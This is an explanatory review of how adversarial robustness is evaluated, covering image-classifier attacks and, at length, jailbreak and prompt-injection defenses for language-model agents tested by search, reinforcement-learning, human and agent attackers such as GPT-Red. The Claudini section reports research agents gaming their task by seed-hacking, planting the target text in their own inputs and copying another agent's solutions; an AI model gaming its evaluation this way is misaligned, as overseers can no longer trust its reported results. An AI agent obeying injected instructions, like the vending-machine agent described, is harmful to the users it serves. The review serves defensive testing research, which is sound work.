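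Most of the broken defenses are also randomized or optimize something for each input, and RobustBench excludes both types from its ranking. DUCAT is more troubling because it appears to satisfy all three of RobustBench's rules, yet AutoAttack overestimates its robustness by up to 29 points. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the model is an ordinary network with extra outputs, and it has useful gradients, no randomness and no test-time optimization. Testers also can't always spot masked gradients from a model's design. *A Curious Case* found severe masking in a model whose only addition was a small, fully differentiable network in front of the classifier.

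Ordinary adversarially trained models have a much better record. Years of stronger automatic attacks have lowered their scores by tenths of a point, and they were also the defenses that survived the tailored attacks of 2018. A plausible reason is that they have no purifier, detector or special output rule for an attacker to exploit, so a well-run gradient attack is already close to a tailored one. A tester can therefore give an AutoAttack score much more weight when adversarial training is the only defense than when the designer has added others.

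Even then, the score holds only for the threat model tested. Nie and colleagues list a network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value that keeps 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit. Its accuracy is 19.2% when the limit applies to the total size of the change instead, and 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the picture.

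## Do fixed test sets mislead for language models too?

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only swap a token for a different one. Text also has no natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit, because attackers can usually write anything in the part of the text they control. Threat models for text therefore state where the attacker can write and what counts as success.

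Most of the research concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for AI agents, which are models that use tools to do things like send email or pay bills. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. As with images, a better attacker may succeed more often than the measured rate.

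Gradient attacks work less well on text than on images. A white-box attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but a step along it usually ends at a point that matches no token. The attack then has to move to a real token nearby and may lose the predicted gain. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize just 20 tokens. The paper calls such attacks unreliable and points out that skilled people routinely do better, whereas on images PGD was far more effective than any human. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to tool-using agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks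 with Agent Swarms* that those results show optimization attacks are less effective on larger and newer models.

No test suite for language models has a track record like AutoAttack's, so many designers test their defenses on stored lists of malicious prompts that worked on earlier models. For prompt injection, testers usually use AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and travel booking. It comes with ready-made attacks, and most testers use a single template that they wrap around each malicious instruction.

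A fixed list of test inputs is a much weaker test than AutoAttack, which computes new altered images for every model. The list's inputs are the same for every model, much like those in the transferred attacks that inflated the robustness figures for several test-time defenses. Developers can also train on a public list. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of benchmark as a test of whether a defense recognizes known injections.

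### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Carlini and Tramèr had already broken many image defenses when they joined Nasr and others to test 12 defenses for language models. Three of the defenses add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four use a separate filter to screen text. The other two run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

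Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose a text, see how the defended system responds, and revise it:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they used on only one defense.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model whose own parameters they updated after each batch of attempts, so that it learned what worked.
- The search attacker kept a pool of candidate texts. One language model rewrote the better ones and another graded the results, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
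- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Researchers tested 12 defenses, choosing for each the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, and success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defenses. AgentDojo's stored attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, while the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time against an attacker that used reinforcement learning.

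Information about the defense helped the attacker. The defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags any action that appears in both runs. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about MELON, and in 95% with the details of the paper and the code.

The gap between stored attacks and the search attacker is widest for two of the prompting defenses. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. Against these defenses, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's stored attacks and above 95% for the search attacker. Their detailed results show how much these rates depend on the underlying model. In each cell below, the first figure is the stored template's success rate and the second is the search attacker's.

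| Model | No added defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign, and attacks succeeded only 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign without Spotlighting. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from Meta-SecAlign itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stored template succeeded in more than a fifth of cases with either defense in place. GPT-5 Mini has a perfect score in all three columns under the stored template, yet the search succeeded against it in about half to three quarters of scenarios.

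Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini a little, since the search's success rate was 28 percentage points lower with it. But the test had only 80 scenarios with one search each, and Nasr and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between runs.

They also caution against using their figures to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. Attack success rates alone can also make a defense look better than it is if it interferes with ordinary use. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the lowest rate among the four filters. But with PIGuard on, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

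The 12 defenses also don't represent every design. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because an injection can't change such a plan and would fail in most of the study's scenarios. They add that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

### What the human attackers add

People broke every defense they attacked. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

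Most individual submissions failed. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, for instance, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded. The system looks very secure by that rate, but it is broken if one successful attack is enough. As with DiffPure, the second standard matters more when attackers can keep trying.

The competition's tables list a 0.0% attack success rate for a few defended models, which seems to contradict the claim that people beat every challenge. Successes may have been too rare to show after rounding. The competition also required the agent to finish the user's task, but the main results drop this condition.

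### The counter-evidence of 2026

Later studies found the same gap between stored and tailored attacks, though often a smaller one. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, stored attacks rarely succeeded against defenses such as PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but tailored attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held, a filter in ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

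Two other papers seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 60 longer and less predictable tasks with 560 attack cases. They tested three recent models, first with AgentDojo's stored template and then with attacks they had written by hand to fit the scenarios. With the handwritten attacks, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5 mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1, and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1, the difference is about three cases out of 560.

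The other paper, *APEX* (2026), introduces a defense that checks each of an agent's actions against what the user authorized. In a test on AgentDojo with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an automated attack called AutoDojo did little better than the stored attack, so *APEX* leaves this setting out of its results. The paper limits this finding to that attack and that model. On another benchmark, the same attack raised the success rate against an undefended agent from 41% to 86%. Across all the tailored tests that *APEX* reports, success rates against undefended agents rose by between 9 and 45 points.

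### Stronger models or weaker attackers?

Newer models resist the stored attacks better, and Li and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers trained them on the well-known templates. That would explain the low starting figures in AgentDyn, but not why the new, hand-written attacks also did badly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attacks themselves, which they call relatively weak against the latest models, and say that research on attacks lags well behind research on defenses.

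The results for GPT-5 Mini support the view that fixed test sets mislead for language models too. With no added defense on the model, the hand-written attacks in AgentDyn succeeded in 2.1% of cases, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone. Successful searches needed a median of 58 queries, so a tester who stopped after a handful would have missed most of the failures.

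The attack that APEX's designers tried gets very few attempts. In their reported tests, it could rewrite each injection at most four times. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), who designed the attack, allow six rounds and tell the attacker only how often an injection succeeds. They also require one injection to work across different user requests, which is realistic but makes the attacker's task harder.

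Even so, the attack raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on the older GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached only 4.6%. The search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard on the related Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used far more queries and had access to the filter's confidence score. Ma, Li and colleagues found that the stored template succeeded in just 0.3% of cases on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a defense that does nothing would look excellent if tested with that template on that model.

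The choice of attack can also change how robust a single defended model appears. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of Meta-SecAlign. Stored attacks rarely worked, and three search methods succeeded on 11%, 16% and 21% of first tries. An earlier attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded on 48%, and PISmith's own attack did better. But when *RAISED* (2026), a paper on another defense, ran the PISmith code, the attack had no partial successes to learn from in most configurations. The paper concludes that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to stored attacks.

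The best evidence comes from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who varied the attacker and the model separately. Their attackers were teams of AI agents that wrote injections and shared notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers had to make the model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives attack success rates for the weakest attacker, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the strongest, built on Gemini 4 Argon.

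| Model under attack | Weakest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is more robust than the older Gemini models, because it did far better against the same attackers. But it got its perfect score in the first column against weak attackers. The strongest attacker succeeded in 34% of the scenarios, and its success rate more than doubled between 150 and 320 queries, so it might rise further with more queries. Both explanations for the small effects of 2026 are therefore partly right, and a tester who has only a weak attacker can't tell how much each contributes.

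These figures don't predict how often an attack on a Google product would succeed. Kurakin and colleagues switched off all protections outside the model, and the tool calls they asked for were mostly harmless, which gave the model fewer signs of an attack. Nearly every attacker succeeded against Kimi K3, a capable Chinese model, so high general ability didn't guarantee resistance.

Attacks written by people also stop being a good test once they are stored as a fixed list. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a large public competition run by the company Gray Swan worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were old attacks replayed on new models, so the result doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could try again.

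Few testers can rerun the strongest attackers on each new model, because most teams keep their code or attacker models private for fear of misuse. Some code is public, including the Siren toolkit, PISmith and AutoDojo. Other teams have used the PISmith and AutoDojo code, so Kurakin and colleagues go too far when they call Siren the only reproducible option. But a public attack can still be a weak test. Siren's attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest of the four Gemini models in the table, with Google's outside protections switched on. An attack by Kurakin and colleagues succeeded in 6, with only 25 queries per scenario.

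## Can tailored attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that tailored attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 of the defenses they studied. Computers already did part of the work. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best way to attack most image defenses was for a person to write code and run it. That person also had to notice problems, such as a flat loss or an attack with the wrong goal, and rewrite the code to fix them. The 2020 claim is about this diagnosis and rewriting, and researchers have since handed more and more of it to search programs and AI agents.

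### Searching through known parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts build most tailored attacks from the same parts. They collected the parts in a library and wrote a program, A³, that looks for the combination that works best against a given defense. (A³ stands for Adaptive AutoAttack, but it isn't the faster attack with almost the same name that Liu and colleagues published a year later.)

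A³ picks one of eight attack algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and settings such as the number of steps. It also picks a loss. Some losses target a particular wrong class, and one pushes the altered image's logits to match those of a natural image, as in the attack on *The Odds are Odd*. A³ can also change the network by deleting a layer or by using BPDA on a step that has no usable gradient. It uses the changed network only to compute altered images, and an image counts as a success only if it fools the original defense.

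There are too many combinations to test each one fully. A³ first tries the network changes with one standard attack. It then tests 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images each, the best 16 on 200 images, and the best four on 400. The best of those four becomes the first attack. A³ repeats the search on the images that this attack failed to break, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

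RobustBench excludes models with mostly zero gradients partly because someone has to choose a suitable BPDA replacement for each one. A³ makes this choice by trying the identity function and two small networks that it trains to imitate the step being replaced. On thermometer encoding, the attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% with the identity function and to 3.7% with the better of the two networks. On defenses that compress each picture as a JPEG, the identity function worked best. A program can therefore make this choice for at least some defenses.

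Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defended models, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so it could handle them all. On ten models, A³ lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the results were within 0.1 points of each other, and later automatic attacks have had similar results. The table shows four harder cases. Its last column gives the best result from an attack that people designed for that defense.

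| Defense | Limit | AutoAttack | A³ | A³, larger budget | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | | 0.16% |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% | |
| Detector with two checks | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | | 0% |
| Detector by Stutz and coauthors | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

For the first k-WTA test, Yao and colleagues removed from the library the kind of attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used, to test A³ without it. A³ found another attack that was nearly as good. Against the detector with two checks, A³ chose a weak form of PGD, which worked because it didn't make the model suspiciously confident. Against the detector by Stutz and coauthors, a sequence of eight attacks beat the best attack the detector's designers had found.

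The largest gains took extra computation. A³ normally allows each attack at most 3 seconds per image, and within that limit it gained only 1.35 points on k-WTA at 4/255. With 30 seconds, accuracy dropped to 17.70%, but the attack took 38 hours, compared with under three for AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues say that the attacks A³ finds usually run faster than AutoAttack, which is true only if search time is excluded. On the most robust RobustBench model they tested, the attack took 226 minutes and the search another 761, for a total of 987 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack.

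A³ shows that a program can do much of the tuning that seemed to need an expert. But A³ can't create components missing from its library, and in 2021 Yao and colleagues thought automated methods couldn't produce truly new attacks. To attack DUCAT, for instance, someone would probably have to add a loss that accounts for the dummy classes.

### Agents that read the defense's code

A language-model agent can read a defense's code and write an attack itself, so it doesn't need a library of parts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test this ability. They started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 that described sufficiently different defenses with public code, and got the code from 46 to run. This produced 51 implementations of real defenses. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course, with code written to be easy to analyze.

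The agent receives the defense's code, the limit on changes to each image and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This threshold is better for comparing agents than for judging defenses. The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking keeps well over half its accuracy under the best known attack, so even that attack would count as a failure. An attack can also count as a success when it leaves a worthless defense with 40% accuracy.

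Carlini and colleagues split the job into four sub-tasks. The agent first runs the defense as a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities, then makes it differentiable. Next it tries an attack with a single gradient step, to check that the gradient is useful, and finally an iterated attack such as PGD. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 implementations, it got 31 running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, completed the single-step attack on 13 and broke 11, or 21%.

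Many of these failures came from outdated software rather than a lack of ideas for attacks. Sixteen of the real defenses used an old version of the software library TensorFlow, and no agent broke any of them, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. Without those 16, the best agent's success rate would be 31%. Giving an agent the published paper that described how to break a defense barely helped.

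The failures at the last step are more relevant to the 2020 claim. The agent could carry out a standard attack but couldn't work out why the attack had failed. When a defense had a gradient that didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it wrote its own gradient function, which returned the sum of the pixel values.

On the simplified defenses, the same agent broke 13 of 24, or 54%. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of them, or 75%, but only 6 of the 51 real ones, which the paper reports as 13%. One chart caption gives the count as 9. Success on the simplified defenses therefore didn't predict success on the real ones. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

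The conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) has higher figures. An agent with Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the simplified ones, and the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. There seem to be no published results for models from 2026, and the public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

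### Claudini: agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (March 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave a coding agent more than 30 published attacks on language models and asked it to write a better one. Most of these are GCG-style attacks, which search for a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen output. The agent reads the earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of computation and uses the score to plan the next version. It writes the program that searches for malicious prompts rather than writing the prompts itself.

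One test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tried them on 40 others. In the other test, the agent developed algorithms to force three small models to output random text. The researchers then used those algorithms against the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions.

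The attack success rates differ between the paper's versions:

| Target | March 2026: earlier attacks | March 2026: agent | November 2026: earlier attacks | November 2026: best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | at most 10% | 40% | under 50% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 56% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

One ICML 2026 listing of *Claudini* has the March figures, and another has the later ones. The agents win in both versions, but their lead on Meta-SecAlign shrank from 44 points to 18. The 82% comes from an older attack after an ordinary tuning program had optimized its settings, so some of the older attacks' weakness was due to poor tuning.

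The result on Meta-SecAlign came from a better standard attack written by an agent. The attack wasn't really tailored, because the agent had never worked on that model. It also had a modest goal, making the model print one word, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues had to make a model misuse its tools. The attack on the safeguard model is closer to a tailored one, but people had already decided which output it should force, and choosing the right goal was often the hardest part of attacking image defenses.

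Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm from the agents. The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings, much as A³ does, although they could also write components they hadn't been given. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

The agents also cheated. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began trying random seeds until one did well and starting each search from the best string of the previous search. The training loss fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but these tricks didn't help on new requests. An agent with GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could put the target text into its own starting input. In another run, it looked up the solutions of a Claude agent on the same machines, and the researchers had to stop it and go back to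 an earlier point. Testers therefore need to check an agent's attack with code that the agent can't change. People make such errors too. For example, the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceeded the 8/255 limit.

Panfilov and colleagues propose that agent-driven searches become the minimum test for any new defense, and say that a defense that fails has no credible claim to robustness. They are right about failure, because a valid attack refutes the claim no matter who or what wrote it. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a defense might pass with one agent and fail with another. In the November version of the paper, the best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 were far better than the tuned older attack at forcing random text, while the best one from GLM-5.1 was worse.

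Attackers for prompt injection differ just as much in strength. *AutoPI* (2026) compared several on AgentDojo with the same target model and the same compute. One reached a success rate of 84.1%, AutoPI's own attacker 68.2% and a third 57.3%. A minimum test would have to specify the attacker and the attack budget, or designers could choose a weak attacker. Even then, a pass is hard to interpret. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, five defenses stopped nearly all stored attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but only one, Progent, also withstood the automated attack. Progent may be robust, or a stronger attacker than AutoDojo might defeat it.

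### GPT-Red and human testers

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trained a model specifically to attack other models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, learned at the same time as the models defending against it. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack works and stays within the rules, while a defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing its task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. Early experiments with a single defender often produced an attacker that relied on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers used many defenders. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

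To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Part of this lead probably comes from practice, since GPT-Red could try out drafts on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers with one attempt per scenario and did much better when it could also try out drafts.

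The human figure may also depend on how OpenAI counted. The paper calls these figures average success rates, so the 13% may describe a typical human attack rather than the best of many. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, most submissions failed, but in each scenario they compared, at least one person succeeded. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and OpenAI still uses human and outside testers.

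GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and three goals, and practiced in a simulation. On the real machine, it then got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. This was a tailored attack that no person wrote, so the 2020 claim no longer holds in general. But people still chose the goals and built the simulation, and nobody has published a comparable success by agents against the hardest image defenses.

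OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%, much lower than against the earlier models. But GPT-Red is no longer an independent test of GPT-5.6, because the model was trained on its attacks. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping some scenarios and types of task out of the training. Outside testers can't check the result with the same attacker, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

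### A repeatable search and a repeatable attack

An automated search can give a different result each time it runs. In the November version of *Claudini*, two independent runs against the safeguard model produced different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red three times on a set of ten data-theft tasks and reported the range as well as the average. A³ varied the least, with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points over three runs.

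Replacing an agent's underlying model causes larger differences. A³ is an ordinary program, and anyone who keeps the code and the software it needs can run it again in ten years. An agent that uses a commercial model works only as long as the company offers that model, so a tester who repeats the test a year later may have to use a newer agent. If the defended model has changed too, a lower score could mean that it became less robust or that the attacker got better. The tester can separate the two by also running the new agent on the old version of the defended model.

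Each run gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, even when results vary between runs. A tester should combine the runs image by image, as with different attacks, instead of averaging them. A large disagreement between runs suggests that further runs would find more successful attacks.

The tester can store any attack an agent finds and rerun it without the agent. For an image classifier, the tester only needs to keep the altered images. Anyone can check that they stay within the limit and feed them to the model, which would help in an acceptance test if a contractor disputes the result. For a language model, the tester also has to keep the exact model version and settings. Panfilov and colleagues had the safeguard model always pick the most probable next token, so that chance played no part in its answers. If a defense is random by design, the same attack can still work on one run and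 fail on another, so the tester has to submit it many times and report how often it works.

Stored attacks are much less useful once the model changes. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one model and replayed them on eight others, and many no longer worked. The stored human attacks from the competition all failed against GPT-5.6. Testers can use such a collection to prove that a particular model has a fault and later to check whether a repair stopped those attacks, but the collection is a fixed list that isn't tailored to a new model.

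Storing the attack program preserves more, because testers can use it to compute new inputs for a new model without running an agent. Panfilov and colleagues published the algorithms that their agents wrote, so anyone can do this. With the same software, settings and random seeds, the results should be nearly identical each time. The success against Meta-SecAlign shows that such a program can work on a model it wasn't written for. But a program that testers run unchanged on every model is a standard attack, and testing a defense with a new design still requires a new search for attacks.

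## How can a tester tell a robust model from a failed attack?

A search for attacks eventually stops finding anything new, whether people or agents run it. The tester then has to decide whether the model is robust or the search was poor. Several checks help, and because they test the attack instead of the defense, a tester can repeat most of them on any model.

### Results that a working attack can't produce

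Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines list dozens of experiments for evaluating defenses. The most useful ones check for results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly.

Without any limit on the change, an attack should succeed on every image, since it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Even a limit of half the color range should reduce any model to guessing, because an attacker can then turn every picture into the same gray rectangle. If a model still scores 60% at that limit, the attack has failed. Testers can also plot the success rate against the size of the allowed change. The curve should never fall, because a larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows.

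An attack should eventually stop improving as the tester adds iterations. If doubling the number of iterations breaks more images, the attack hadn't finished, and the measured accuracy depends on when the tester stopped. Limiting the iterations makes little sense, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. This check would have shown that the ten PGD steps used in the original test of the ensemble trained to disagree were too few. But an attack that never moves, such as PGD with a zero gradient, also passes this check, so a tester needs the unlimited attack as well.

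Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has all the same information and could run the same attack. If a black-box attack fools the model on images where gradient attacks failed, the gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench's automatic warning is a version of this check. For the same reason, PGD should beat a one-step attack and random noise, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. They also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted label, because some defenses distort the probabilities. If the defense uses randomness, the tester can fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

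A failed check suggests that the attack is weak, but the model may still be robust. For example, the most robust of Croce and Hein's MNIST models kept 93.97% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack and 94.88% under the best gradient attack. The gradient attacks had therefore missed some adversarial examples, yet a proof shows that the model is robust on 93.32% of the test images.

Passing every check is also weak evidence that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn testers not to work through their list mechanically. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy all of them. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses at the time, did not meet every item.

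### Six signs of a failing attack

The checks so far compare final results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) also examines what happens while a gradient attack runs. It describes six ways such attacks fail, each with a sign that software can detect.

| Failure | Sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
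| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random points, as in EOT |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or another step size |
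| Wrong target | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defense with a suitable loss |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Another loss |

Lost successes came from a programming error in the four most widely used attack libraries. Their versions of PGD returned the last image of the search, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. Software can make this fix and most of the others in the first four rows. The fixes in the last two rows require someone to design a new loss, which Pintor and colleagues concede is hard to automate. Designing a loss is also much of the work in a tailored attack.

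Pintor and colleagues tried the method on seven defenses, using 100 images for each. Earlier studies had found flaws in the original tests of six of them. They added the seventh, Deep Neural Rejection, to show that the signs can also reveal failures in tests of detectors like it. All seven original tests showed at least one of the signs. The table gives each defense's accuracy under the original attack, the two APGD attacks and the repaired attack. For JPEG compression, the first three figures come from attacks transferred from the undefended network.

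| Defense | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-WTA | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One part of the detector with two checks | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
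| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the seven defenses, the better of the two APGD attacks matched the repaired attack to within two points, which is only two images. But which APGD attack worked depended on the defense. Defensive distillation makes a model extremely confident, so cross-entropy gave no usable gradient, and the software reported this. On the detector with two checks, the DLR version got stuck, which the software also reported. On k-WTA, even the repaired attack showed signs of an unfinished search, so 9% was probably too high. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of similar networks to almost zero.

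No sign appeared for two control models, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Pintor and colleagues then attacked six models published as robust, and the dead-end sign appeared for all six. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too harsh for five of the models. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images for each of the five, so APGD can evidently get stuck on these models. But all five are adversarially trained, and stronger attacks have barely lowered the scores of such models.

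On the sixth model, by Stutz and coauthors, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. This warning was probably justified, because Yao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a detector by the same designers far below its AutoAttack score. A failed unlimited attack is therefore a good reason to try another attack, but it doesn't indicate how much the score will fall. Even without a warning, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that none remain.

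### Planting an adversarial example

The 2019 checklist also advises testers to try any new attack on a model that they have deliberately made vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this advice into a test with a score. They change the defended model as little as possible, plant an adversarial example in it and see whether the attack finds one. The procedure for one test image is as follows:

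1. Generate 999 random versions of the image that stay slightly inside the 8/255 limit. Generate one more version exactly at the limit, with every color value moved up or down by the full 8 levels.
2. Run all these versions through the defended network, but stop before its last layer. The result is a list of internal features for each version.
3. Train a new last layer that sorts these features into two classes, "inside" and "edge". It has to classify every version correctly, or the tester skips the image.
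4. Attach the new layer to the rest of the network, which stays unchanged. The original image now belongs to the "inside" class, so the version at the limit is a guaranteed adversarial example.
5. Run the original attack on this modified model with its original type of search and settings, and record whether it finds any allowed change that produces the answer "edge".

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images. An attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the attack needs a score of at least 95% to pass. An attack that scores lower is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist, so its failure on the original model is weak evidence of robustness.

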